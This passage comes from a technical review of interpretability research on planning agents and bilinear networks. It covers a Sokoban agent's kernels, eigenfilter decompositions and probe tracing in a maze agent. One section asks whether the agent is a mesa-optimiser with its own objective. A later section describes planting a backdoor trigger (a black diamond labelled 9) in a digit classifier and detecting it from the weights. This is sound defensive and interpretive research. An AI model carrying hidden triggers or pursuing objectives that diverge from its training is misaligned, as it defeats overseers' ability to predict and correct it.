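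They also trained new agents that could stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. As the penalty for standing still shrank, these agents stood still more and walked in circles less, while the combined number of steps stayed roughly constant. This makes it unlikely that most of the circling is accidental.

It is less clear what starts and ends the pacing. A probe trained to detect pacing had an F1 score of 31, compared with 13 for always answering yes, so the network may have no distinct signal for it. An agent could pace because no route is strong enough yet to produce a push, but the researchers have not traced this through the kernels.

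### When the kernels form, and in which networks

The 2025 analysis also covers saved copies of the agent from different stages of training. For each copy, Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the weights from each direction's short-term channels to themselves (self) and to other directions (cross), then computed

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

A value of +1 means that each direction strengthens itself and inhibits the others. The measure was about −1 for the first 10 million training steps and reached +1 by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through the 2 billion steps of training.

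This shows that the pattern appears early, but not that it is strong by then. The measure is exactly +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, whatever their size, so weights of 0.01 and −0.01 give the same result as 0.5 and −0.2, which are roughly the values at the end of training. The weights started close to zero and kept growing long after 19 million steps. The agent's benefit from extra time also took longer to develop, with most of the increase in the first 70 million steps.

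Because a single network could have learned an unusual solution, the researchers trained four more from different random starting points and labelled their channels automatically, using an AUC threshold of 0.95. On the original network, this method recovered the hand-labelled box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%.

| Network | Box channels | Agent channels | Long-term | Short-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
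| Original | 31 | 7 | 5 | 33 |
| Second | 21 | 7 | 2 | 26 |
| Third | 28 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Fourth | 27 | 8 | 5 | 30 |
| Fifth | 27 | 6 | 5 | 28 |

The averaged extension kernels looked alike in all the networks, and most networks showed the winner-takes-all pattern. This architecture seems to reliably learn something similar when trained on Sokoban. However, the researchers compared only channels and average weights, and did not repeat the tests with forced walls or severed kernels on the new networks. They also did not study other architectures this way, and a transformer or a network without memory might learn a different algorithm.

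### Does the account hold for every board?

Taufeeque and colleagues contrast explanations that hold only for a single language-model prompt with "weight-level analysis that applies to all inputs". The claim holds for some steps of the analysis. For example, the merged 9×9 kernels give the encoder's exact contribution to a gate for any input image.

The step from weights to an algorithm is less rigorous. The clean patterns for straight extension and turning are averages over many kernels. Most of the individual kernels that the paper shows from "box down" channels to other "box down" channels lack the ideal pattern. Channels with the same label also differ in their activations, as the split between short-term and long-term channels shows. If their activations were the same, their kernels would act together as a single kernel, and the average would be the right summary.

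The gates also make the effect of a fixed weight depend on the input. A kernel that adds 1 to the sum inside gate j raises the gate from 0.50 to 0.73 if the rest of the sum is 0, but only from 0.993 to 0.998 if the rest is 5. ReLU causes the same difficulty in other networks.

The simplified account omits the stored cell state and the 21 unlabelled channels. Omitting the cell state reduces performance by 21.28%, so the remaining formula describes a noticeably weaker player. The unlabelled channels seem to matter more on difficult levels. The researchers suspect these channels hold rules of thumb that influence the choice of moves through the short-term path channels.

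Some of the agent's behaviour is still unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to a second box and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The account does not explain how or when it switches. Changing the shape of an obstacle slightly, or moving the agent by one square, can also change which plan the agent follows for no apparent reason. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other.

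The agent solves the 20×20 level from the backtracking study but fails on the same design at 30×30 and 40×40. It fails because the activation fades as a path gets longer. Training on 10×10 boards never required the kernels to carry the activation further, and scaling up the weights partly fixes this. The failure can be explained from the kernels, but summarizing them as "extend the path until it meets a wall" leaves out the fading and so wrongly predicts success at every size.

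The labels therefore limit where the account applies. The researchers derived them from activations on one family of levels, and a kernel from "box right" to "box right" means "keep going right" only where both channel labels are still accurate. However, the account's predictions about unusual situations, such as the agent's preference for the longer route, have been correct.

### A learned optimiser?

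As well as explaining the Sokoban agent, Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to find a real example of a mesa-optimiser, which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had described in theory in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. That paper defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possibilities, such as plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces is also an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

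Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, because behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it does no searching; its designer searched for a good design. The weights are an appropriate place to look for this internal structure.

FAR.AI began calling the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimiser before it had examined the agent's kernels. *Pacing outside the box* used the term in 2024, mainly because extra time improved the agent's play. One reader asked how anyone could tell whether the agent was searching or just using the time to extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network would. In a more cautious paper from the same year, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They reported,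 with low confidence, that the agent did not do this. The amount of extra time a level needed also did not match the work required by A*, a standard search algorithm.

A year later, evidence from the kernels had changed the researchers' view. In *Interpreting learned search*, they state that an agent of this kind exists and that they have found its planning process and its learned value function. They use "value function" to mean the activations in the path channels, which rise along promising routes, fall along blocked ones and determine which route the agent keeps.

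The kernel evidence answers much of the reader's question. The network holds two partial routes at once, extends them according to the rules of movement, drops those that hit walls and suppresses all but one. This account is far more specific than "extracting more complex features", which could describe almost any network.

It is less clear whether the network evaluates its plans. In the experiment with two routes, the agent chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one, which added at least six steps and lost at least 0.6 points. The activation reflected which route had connected more strongly, not which would earn more reward. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the path channels do not capture plan length, and they regard the difference from the training reward as benign. They could also reply that a mesa-optimiser can have its own objective, and that "a connected route from this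 box to a target" is one. The network's separate value output does estimate future reward, probably by counting the squares on the planned path, but nothing shows that the network uses this estimate to choose between plans.

The requirement of an explicit objective is another obstacle. Targets enter the computation through kernels that start paths and kernels that stop them, and no known part of the network scores a complete plan for all four boxes. The network plans for each box separately, and in one level the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. Counting the rules for starting and stopping paths as an explicit objective would weaken the requirement so much that many simple path-finding rules would meet it.

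An earlier project at FAR.AI had already encountered this problem. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network trained on solved examples to mark the path between two points in a maze. The network appears to work by marking dead ends and spreading the marks until only the path remains. The paper describes it as "technically a learned optimizer", since it can connect any two points, but with a range of goals too narrow to teach much about more capable systems. The Sokoban agent handles movable boxes, choices between routes and plans of up to fifty steps, but as far as anyone has shown, its goals are still limited to connecting boxes to targets.

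Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues have described the agent in different ways. Their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, still presents it as a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser, but describes it as having only "sort of a value function". The abstract of the published paper mentions neither, and instead describes a "planning-like algorithm" and part of a learned transition model, a model of how moves change the board. The evidence supports the abstract's description well, but whether the agent is a mesa-optimiser depends on how loosely one reads "objective" and "evaluate".

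The label also implies less than it may seem to. The concept was motivated by concern about systems that pursue harmful goals coherently in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search makes such coherence likely, but note that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it. An agent that builds routes square by square, and loses them when the board gets too large, could meet their definition and still be a poor guide to the systems they had in mind.

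## Bilinear layers: a network whose weights can be decomposed exactly

Researchers had to label the Sokoban agent's channels before they could read its kernels, and the agent's gates still made a weight's effect depend on the input. Researchers can avoid that dependence by choosing a different architecture before training.

A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of the same inputs for each output and multiplies them together:

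g(x) = (xW) ⊙ (xV)

Here x is the list of inputs, W and V are matrices of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The multiplication takes the place of ReLU. Many language models use gated linear units, which also multiply two weighted sums but first pass one of them through a nonlinear function. A bilinear layer leaves that function out. Pearce and colleagues credit Lee Sharkey with suggesting in 2023 that leaving it out would make networks easier to interpret.

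The imaginary maze unit, active when the goal is to the right unless a wall is in the way, has a simple bilinear version:

g × (1 − w) = g − gw

The constant input 1 lets the layer represent single inputs as well as products. The exception for walls is now a weight of −1 on the product gw. A researcher can read this weight even if the goal and a wall never appeared together in the recorded games.

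### Writing a layer as a sum of squares

Take one output, and let w and v be the two lists of weights that feed it. Its value is

(w · x)(v · x) = sum over i and j of w_i v_j x_i x_j = xᵀBx

where B is the matrix with entries B_ij = w_i v_j. An expression of this kind is a quadratic form. Pearce and colleagues call B an interaction matrix, because each entry is the weight on one pair of inputs.

B₁₂ and B₂₁ both multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum affects the output. Replacing each such pair of entries with its average gives a symmetric matrix that produces the same output for every x:

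B_sym = ½(B + Bᵀ)

A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are their eigenvalues, then

xᵀBx = λ₁(f₁ · x)² + λ₂(f₂ · x)² + …

The decomposition is exact, and computing it requires no recorded data. Each term is the square of the input's component along one direction, multiplied by that direction's eigenvalue.

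For example, suppose that an output computes x₁x₂, so that w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). B has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. B_sym has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are +½, for the direction (1, 1)/√2, and −½, for the direction (1, −1)/√2, which gives

x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the terms are 4 and −1, and their sum is 3.

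Because the projections are squared, an eigenvector's term is the same for a pattern and its negative. A direction with a large eigenvalue also may not affect the agent's play. If the agent's inputs never have a component along f, the term for f is always zero, just as the large weight on r contributed nothing in the imaginary unit.

### Why a single channel has at most two nonzero eigenvalues

The product x₁x₂ has two nonzero eigenvalues, and no single output can have more, however many inputs it has. If an input is perpendicular to both w and v, B_sym turns it into zero. The nonzero eigenvalues must therefore come from the plane that contains w and v, which has room for only two perpendicular directions. They are

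λ = ½(w · v ± |w||v|)

where |w| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists. Unless w and v are parallel, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative.

Researchers are often more interested in a mixture of outputs, such as the combination that makes the agent more likely to move up. If the mixture gives output a the weight u_a, its interaction matrix is

Q = u₁B₁ + u₂B₂ + … + u_mB_m

Each output can contribute two nonzero eigenvalues, so Q can have up to 2m of them, or one per input if there are fewer than 2m inputs. For example, the mixture x₁x₂ + 3x₃x₄ has the four eigenvalues ½, −½, 3/2 and −3/2.

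Oozeer and colleagues found this contrast in a trained agent, where single channels had two nonzero eigenvalues and a chosen mixture had many. They concluded that the individual channels are not an informative basis. But the algebra limits a single channel to two nonzero eigenvalues even when the weights are random, so the limit is not evidence about what the agent learned. The rate at which a mixture's eigenvalues shrink is more informative, because training can change it.

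The researcher still has to choose the mixture. In a shallow classifier, each possible answer supplies one. When no choice is obvious, Pearce and colleagues put all the interaction matrices into one large table, with a row for each output, and find the mixtures that account for most of the weights. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the top mixture separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, mainly 5.

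### Eigenfilters

Oozeer and colleagues extended the decomposition to convolutional layers. To compute one output channel at one square, a bilinear convolution takes in a K×K patch from each of n input channels. Flattening these patches gives a list p of nK² numbers. The two sets of kernels flatten into lists u and v of the same length, so the output at that square is

(u · p)(v · p) = pᵀBp

B is now an nK²×nK² matrix, or 288×288 with 3×3 kernels and 32 input channels. Each eigenvector's 288 entries reshape into 32 blocks of 3×3 weights, which form a small image filter, or eigenfilter. Since a convolution uses the same weights at every square, one set of eigenfilters describes the layer across the whole board.

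Suppose an input channel is 1 on open squares and 0 on walls, and an output channel multiplies each square's value, x₁, by the value of the square to its right, x₂. The output is again x₁x₂, and it marks the squares from which a mouse can step right. One eigenfilter adds the two values to measure how open the pair is, and the other subtracts them to detect an edge between wall and floor.

| Square | Square to its right | Openness term | Edge term | Output |
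|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The openness filter also responds when only one square is open, but the edge filter cancels that response. Someone who looked only at the positive eigenfilter would wrongly conclude that the channel responds to any open square.

### Findings in image and language models

Pearce and colleagues decomposed a digit classifier that had a single bilinear layer. Each digit had 512 eigenvalues, and only a small fraction were far from zero. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two matched the lower part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors were similar across networks trained from different random starting points, with cosine similarities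 of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

The weights also revealed overfitting. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors relied on pixels near the edge of the image, which are active in fewer than 1% of images. Pearce and colleagues used these pixels to construct patterns that made the network misclassify digits. Testing on ordinary images would probably not reveal this weakness.

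Pearce and colleagues also tried a public challenge to work out the rule behind a classifier's yes-or-no answers. The rule was to answer yes if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target picture. The formula squares an image's match with the eigenvector, so the negative counts as well. However, their method did not work on the challenge's original network, so they explained only the bilinear network they had trained.

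In a 33-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories, they used sparse autoencoder features as the layer's inputs and outputs. One output feature is active at negations such as "not" and makes positive words more likely. Its two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are almost equal and opposite, as they are for the product x₁x₂. The feature works much like a product, since it needs both a negation and an input feature that favours negative words. A prediction using only the eigenvectors for these two eigenvalues had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation.

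Pearce and colleagues picked that example because it was clear, but they also measured many features in three models with up to 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, a single eigenvector predicted its strength with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, most features had correlations above 0.75.

These results depend heavily on the autoencoders. In the largest model, training an autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The weight decomposition is exact, but the directions it explains come from recorded activations, and poor directions can make a simple layer look complicated.

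### Bilinear agents on four games

The method is useful for agents only if bilinear networks can learn to play. Oozeer and colleagues tested this on Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball, four games from the ProcGen collection, whose levels are randomly generated. They simplified IMPALA, a convolutional architecture for reinforcement learning, by removing some convolutional layers, then trained a ReLU version and a bilinear version, which they call Bimpala.

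The researchers report that the bilinear agents matched the ReLU agents and occasionally did better. Their learning curves generally rose faster and ended at a higher average reward. Their policies had lower entropy, meaning they spread probability over fewer moves. The bilinear agents also had higher unexplained variance, a sign that their value output predicted future rewards less well.

The researchers compared the agents only on easy levels, because these take fewer training steps, and they reported learning curves but no table of final scores. Some of the bilinear agents' advantage may also come from extra weights, since a bilinear convolution has two sets of kernels and an ordinary one has only one. The experiment is good evidence that bilinear agents can learn these games, but it doesn't show whether they can match full-sized ReLU agents on hard levels.

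Comparisons on other tasks suggest that bilinear layers reduce performance only slightly, if at all. Pearce and colleagues found that a language model with SwiGLU, a common gated unit, needed 6% less training data than a bilinear one to reach the same loss. With equal training time, the difference almost vanished. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models with about 500 million parameters. Switching from SwiGLU to bilinear layers made almost no difference. Replacing the usual attention with a bilinear version as well increased the data needed by about 4%. Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better, partly because the training setup was designed for ordinary attention.

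In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) tried to close the gap by putting a mild nonlinear function back into the layer. This raised accuracy on images of clothing from 84.6% to 86.2%. The most important eigenvectors stayed close to those of a bilinear network, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95. But the layer is no longer quadratic, so the eigenvectors describe it only approximately.

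### Networks that already use ReLU

The decomposition cannot explain an existing ReLU network such as the maze agent. A researcher could train a bilinear agent on the same mazes, but it might choose differently between the cheese and the corner.

Another option is to approximate the existing network. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the quadratic function that comes closest to a trained layer on average, assuming that its inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of several. For a single ReLU whose input has mean 0 and variance 1, the result is

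ReLU(x) ≈ 0.2 + 0.5x + 0.2x²

This explains about 97% of the variance in the ReLU's output. But at x = −10, far outside the usual range, the formula gives 15.2 and the ReLU gives 0.

Belrose and Rigg applied the method to a digit classifier with one hidden layer. Their quadratic approximations explained more than 95% of the variance in its outputs. They also made linear approximations, which used ten directions. When they removed those directions from the test images, the original network's accuracy fell to about chance, although people could still read the digits. This is good evidence that the approximations had identified what the network relied on.

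The method is harder to apply to agents. It covers only one hidden layer, and the activations inside an agent may be far from normally distributed. Computing the approximation becomes impractical beyond the second degree. Even for digit images, the exact calculation for a realistic mixture was too large, because 784 pixels have 307,720 distinct products and squares. So Belrose and Rigg started from a simpler solution and improved it by training on random samples.

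Pearce and colleagues instead converted an existing model. TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, uses SwiGLU, which contains a nonlinear function that becomes linear when one of its settings is zero. They gradually lowered this setting to zero over 120 million tokens (pieces of text), then trained the model on another 280 million. Its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text with SwiGLU unchanged. The conversion works because SwiGLU already multiplies two weighted sums, whereas a plain ReLU layer has only one. In either case, the final weights belong to a modified model.

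A bilinear autoencoder leaves the original model unchanged. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on the activations of ordinary language models. Each feature is a quadratic form, so it can pick out a curved region of activations rather than the single direction that an ordinary autoencoder's feature picks out. The researchers can work out the region's shape from the autoencoder's weights, but these weights describe patterns in the recorded activations, not how the model computed them.

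### Pooling and depth

The bilinear agent also contains max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of a channel. Which value is largest depends on the observation, so max pooling causes much the same problem as ReLU. The eigenfilters describe each bilinear layer exactly, but no single polynomial describes the whole agent. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that future work study how linear or quadratic pooling would affect performance. Average pooling, for example, is a weighted sum, so a researcher could merge it into the weights of the next layer.

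Even without pooling, a deep bilinear network expands into too many terms to write out. One bilinear layer produces products of two inputs, a second produces products of up to four, and L layers produce products of up to 2^L. The bilinear agent has six bilinear convolutions and a bilinear fully connected layer, so it could produce products of up to 128 inputs. A network with 15 such layers, the number of convolutional layers in the maze agent, could produce products of up to 32,768.

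*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that works through the network one layer at a time. It first rescales the layers, starting from the input, without changing what the network computes. It then works back from the output to find how much each hidden direction contributes to the whole network, and drops the directions that contribute least.

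They tested it on a network with three bilinear layers that reads house numbers in photographs. The algorithm could drop about 70% of the hidden dimensions without lowering accuracy. Decomposing each layer separately suggested that the network used 83 to 229 dimensions at different depths. Taking the whole network into account reduced the estimate to 2 to 13. Oozeer and colleagues decompose their agent one layer at a time, so they could be missing similar structure.

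The network was simpler than its degree suggests. In the first two layers, interactions involving the constant input made up about 90% of the size of the weights. Multiplying by a constant leaves a weighted sum, so these layers were mostly linear, and the researchers could trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to recognisable digits in the image. It isn't known whether an agent's early layers would be as simple. Networks of this kind with one to four layers scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below ReLU networks of the same depth.

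Another approach compares whole networks without interpreting their parts. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use the weights to calculate a score for how closely two networks' outputs would agree, on average, on normally distributed inputs. The score is 1 only if one network's outputs are always the same positive multiple of the other's. This calculation also proceeds layer by layer and works for deep networks, as long as they are made of bilinear layers or similar parts.

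They tested it on a house-number classifier with a hidden backdoor. In the last part of training, they stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the images and labelled them 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond and still did well on normal ones. The researchers then measured how clearly each method separated copies of the network saved before the stamped images were introduced from copies saved afterwards.

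| What the researchers compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Similarity calculated from the weights | 0.24 |
| The same, for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Testing with the diamond worked best, but a researcher would already have to know about the diamond. The calculated similarity detected the change without any images and pointed to the right digit. It could still miss a trigger that has little effect on random inputs, and it requires a copy of the network from before the change. A similar comparison might show that two agents that behave the same in training would behave differently elsewhere, but not which goal each would pursue.

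### Finding meaning in exact components

An exact decomposition may still be hard to understand. Pearce and colleagues warn that an eigenvector may not correspond to a single concept, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular to one another and the concepts a network uses may not be.

*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect cleaner components. It analyses a bilinear network that learns to match a fixed target matrix. Under the paper's assumptions, the network learns the strength of each component of the target independently, so a researcher could later remove one component without disturbing the rest. But the argument assumes that the network's components already line up with the target's. An agent trained by reward also has no fixed target matrix, so it is unclear how much of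 the result applies to such agents.

The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes nearly all interpretability work of this kind as recent, and calls interpretability one of the least developed areas it covers. Oozeer and colleagues had trouble interpreting their agent's eigenvectors without data, and looking at the game images that activated an eigenvector most strongly didn't help much either. They made more progress when they started with a known concept, the position of the cheese, and used a probe to choose which mixture of channels to decompose.

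## Tracing a probe back to the weights that feed it

A probe's weights specify a mixture of channels, but they can't show how an agent computes what the probe reads. In a bilinear network, a researcher can decompose any such mixture exactly. In a protocol built on this, Oozeer and colleagues train a probe for a concept, extract channel directions from its weights, and find the eigenfilters in the preceding bilinear layer that write to those directions.

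The test of this tracing method used a bilinear agent trained on the standard ProcGen maze game. It is a different agent from the one Langosco and colleagues trained, and there is no evidence that the bilinear agent prefers a corner to the cheese.

### Separating channels from positions

A probe on a convolutional layer has one weight for every channel at every position. The eigenfilter decomposition needs a single weight per channel, because a convolution applies the same filters at every position. The researchers therefore use singular value decomposition to separate the probe's channel pattern from its position pattern.

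Let W be the probe's weights, arranged with a row for each channel and a column for each position. The decomposition writes W as a sum:

W = σ₁s₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂s₂v₂ᵀ + …

The s_j are mutually perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per channel, and the v_j are mutually perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per position. Each term is one channel pattern whose strength varies across the board, and the singular value σ_j gives the term's size. The terms are ordered from largest to smallest, and the first m give the best m-term approximation to W. Term j accounts for a share σ_j² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) of the variance.

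Suppose a small probe has these weights:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 0.6 | 4 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | −0.8 | 3 | 0 |

The largest term has σ₁ = 5, channel pattern (0.8, 0.6) and position pattern (0, 1, 0). The other has σ₂ = 1, channel pattern (0.6, −0.8) and position pattern (1, 0, 0). The first accounts for 25/26 (96%) of the variance, so this probe mostly responds to one mixture of channels at position 2.

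### From channel directions to eigenfilters

Each s_j can now serve as the output mixture for the bilinear layer. The researcher sums the interaction matrices of the layer's output channels, using the entries of s_j as weights, then computes the eigenvectors of the sum. The table gives the shapes, with illustrative sizes, for a layer of width w and height h, with n input channels, C output channels and K×K kernels.

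| Object | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | w × h × C | 16 × 16 × 32 |
| The same, reshaped (W) | C × wh | 32 × 256 |
| One channel direction (s_j) | C | 32 |
| One position pattern (v_j) | wh | 256 |
| All interaction matrices | nK² × nK² × C | 288 × 288 × 32 |
| Their mixture for s_j | nK² × nK² | 288 × 288 |
| One eigenfilter | K × K × n | 3 × 3 × 32 |

In the example, each mixture has 288 eigenfilters, of which at most 64 have nonzero eigenvalues. Putting the pieces together, the bilinear layer's contribution to the probe's score is

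sum over j, p and i of σ_j × v_j[p] × λ_ji × (f_ji · x_p)²

where p runs over positions, x_p is the patch of input around p, and f_ji and λ_ji are the eigenfilters and eigenvalues for s_j. Oozeer and colleagues rank the eigenfilters by the size of σ_jλ_ji. This ranking leaves out v_j, so it measures how strongly a filter writes to the channel direction but not where on the board the probe uses the result.

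Reversing both s_j and v_j leaves W unchanged but flips the sign of every eigenvalue. A "positive" eigenfilter therefore raises the probe's score only at positions where v_j is positive.

### A cheese detector made of two filters

The researchers trained probes to detect cheese at position (8, 14), using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without cheese. Probes on most layers had F1 scores near 100%. In the probe they decomposed, the largest component accounted for 30% of the variance, and it took 16 components to reach 90%.

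They then decomposed a bilinear layer towards the largest component and examined the top positive and top negative eigenfilters. The positive filter responded most strongly at the cheese but also to other patterns in the maze. The negative filter cancelled much of the response to those patterns without erasing the response to the cheese. For example, the positive filter might add 9 at the cheese and 4 at a corner of a wall, while the negative filter subtracts 2 and 4, so the totals would be 7 and 0.

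This is the protocol's most interesting result, because it breaks a probe's single score into parts of the agent's computation. But the evidence is only pictures of how the two filters respond in pairs of mazes with and without cheese. The researchers do not report how accurately the two filters alone would detect cheese, and they examined only the component that explains 30% of the variance.

The large number of components is also a little surprising, since a probe that detected one mixture of channels at one position would have only one. Some extra components are to be expected in early layers, where the picture of the cheese may cover several positions, but others may be artifacts of the probe's training.

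*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows how such accidents can arise in probes fitted by least squares, which give large weights to directions in which activations hardly vary. If the directions are uncorrelated, each one's weight is its covariance with the label divided by its own variance. A useful direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.4 therefore gets a weight of 0.4, while a spurious one with variance 0.01 and covariance 0.02 gets a weight of 2. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, can reverse this order. Adding 0.1 to both variances, as one common penalty does, changes the weights to 0.36 and 0.18.

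Moderate regularization made probe directions better for changing behaviour in a toy transformer and the language model Llama-2-7B, but too much made them worse again. Oozeer and colleagues do not mention regularizing their probes. If a probe's largest component is partly spurious, the decomposition will still produce exact eigenfilters for it, and some of them will explain a direction the agent doesn't use.

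A simple check would be to retrain the probe from several random starting points and see whether the cheese eigenfilters stay the same. If they changed from one probe to the next, it would be hard to treat them as part of the agent's mechanism. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which probes puzzle-solving networks, found that accurate probes for mazes did not always recover the same direction when training was repeated.

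### Detecting cheese is too easy

The probe already scored 99.88% on the output of the agent's first convolution. Cheese looks different from walls and floor, so one layer of filters is enough to make it easy to detect. A probe would probably score equally well on an agent trained to avoid cheese, so we can infer little about the agent's goals from the high scores.

The choice of mazes made the task even easier, because the second set contained no cheese and so the probe never had to distinguish cheese at (8, 14) from cheese elsewhere. Mazes with the cheese in other places would have better tested whether the layers represent its position.

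*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also found little difference between probe scores in another maze task. Its probes predicted how long an agent would take to reach a goal, and scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether they were given the goal's raw coordinates, a random transformation of them, or a learned representation. In a fixed maze, anything that identifies the goal also determines its distance, so a strong enough probe succeeds on all three.

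In the bilinear maze agent, the lower scores are more informative than the high ones. The agent's six bilinear convolutions are in residual blocks, which add a layer's output to its input. Information can therefore bypass the bilinear layer through this skip connection. The researchers trained probes both on each block's output and on the bilinear layer's output alone.

| Residual block | Whole block, F1 | Bilinear layer alone, F1 |
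|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.88% | 59.28% |
| 2 | 100% | 69.07% |
| 3 | 100% | 42.75% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 69.07% |
| 6 | 100% | 40.12% |

With equal numbers of mazes of each kind, a probe that always answered "cheese" would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of 67%. None of the bilinear layers scored much higher. The near-perfect scores for the blocks therefore seem to depend mainly on information that arrived through the skip connections.

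This is a problem for the protocol because the eigenfilters describe only what the bilinear layer adds. The layer may contribute little to the probe's success even if two of its filters respond clearly to cheese. The low scores could also mean that some probes trained badly. A score of exactly 0% suggests that the probe never answered "cheese" correctly, which is odd for a layer whose input contains the answer. The researcher could settle the matter by splitting the block probe's score for each maze into the part from the skip connection and the part from the bilinear layer, then seeing which part changes when the cheese disappears.

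### What the ablations show

Oozeer and colleagues also tested how much of the network the agent needs. They removed eigenvectors and had the agent play the same 20 mazes for each set of ablations, stopping after 200 steps.

| Where | What they kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear fully connected layer | One eigenvector per action | Near 100% success |
| Last bilinear convolution | Nothing | Solves mazes, but in more steps |
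| Last bilinear convolution | Two eigenfilters per channel | Full performance |
| All bilinear convolutions | Nothing | Reaches the step limit |
| All bilinear convolutions | One eigenfilter per channel | Solves mazes, with some wrong moves |
| All bilinear convolutions | Two eigenfilters per channel | Full performance |

Each channel of a bilinear layer has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, so keeping two eigenfilters per channel loses nothing. The two results with full performance were therefore guaranteed. They confirm that the decomposition and the code are correct, but they are not discoveries about the agent. The researchers note that the result shows only that the positive and negative filters must work together.

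Keeping only one eigenfilter per channel changes the network. In the earlier example of a channel that marks where a mouse can step right, dropping the negative filter would make the output ¼ instead of 0 when one of the two squares is a wall. The agent would then receive a weak signal that a blocked step was possible. Such errors would fit the wrong moves the researchers observed, although they did not trace those moves to particular filters.

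The result for actions is the most substantial. Each action's score depends on a mixture of many outputs, and its interaction matrix has many sizeable eigenvalues, one of them very large and positive. Keeping only the top eigenvector reduces the bilinear part of each action's score to a single term, λ(f · x)². The agent can apparently choose its moves by comparing one squared pattern match per action. This greatly simplifies the last step, but the researchers did not determine what the patterns represent.

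Removing the last bilinear convolution only slowed the agent, which suggests that this layer refines a decision that earlier layers have mostly made. The agent can still act without the layer because the skip connection carries the earlier activations past it.

All of these results come from tests on only 20 mazes. Even if an agent solved all 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The 200-step limit is also generous for easy mazes, since an agent moving at random would sometimes find the cheese. The number of steps is therefore a better measure than the success rate.

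### Testing whether the cheese filters matter

In their introduction, Oozeer and colleagues say they demonstrate the causal relevance of linear probes in intermediate layers. Their ablations partly support this, since removing eigenfilters in general affects play. But they link the probe to the cheese eigenfilters only by calculation, and none of the reported ablations removes those filters and measures whether the agent still goes to the cheese.

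The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Let A[p] be the bilinear layer's output channels at position p, and let f₊ and f₋ be the two cheese filters, with eigenvalues λ₊ and λ₋. Subtracting their contribution gives

A′[p] = A[p] − s₁ × (λ₊(f₊ · x_p)² + λ₋(f₋ · x_p)²)

Since s₁ has length 1, this removes exactly what the two filters write to the cheese direction and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged.

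To measure cheese-seeking, the researcher could choose mazes with a fork and make two copies of each, with the cheese at the end of the left branch in one and the right branch in the other. A suitable score would be

P(left when the cheese is left) − P(left when the cheese is right)

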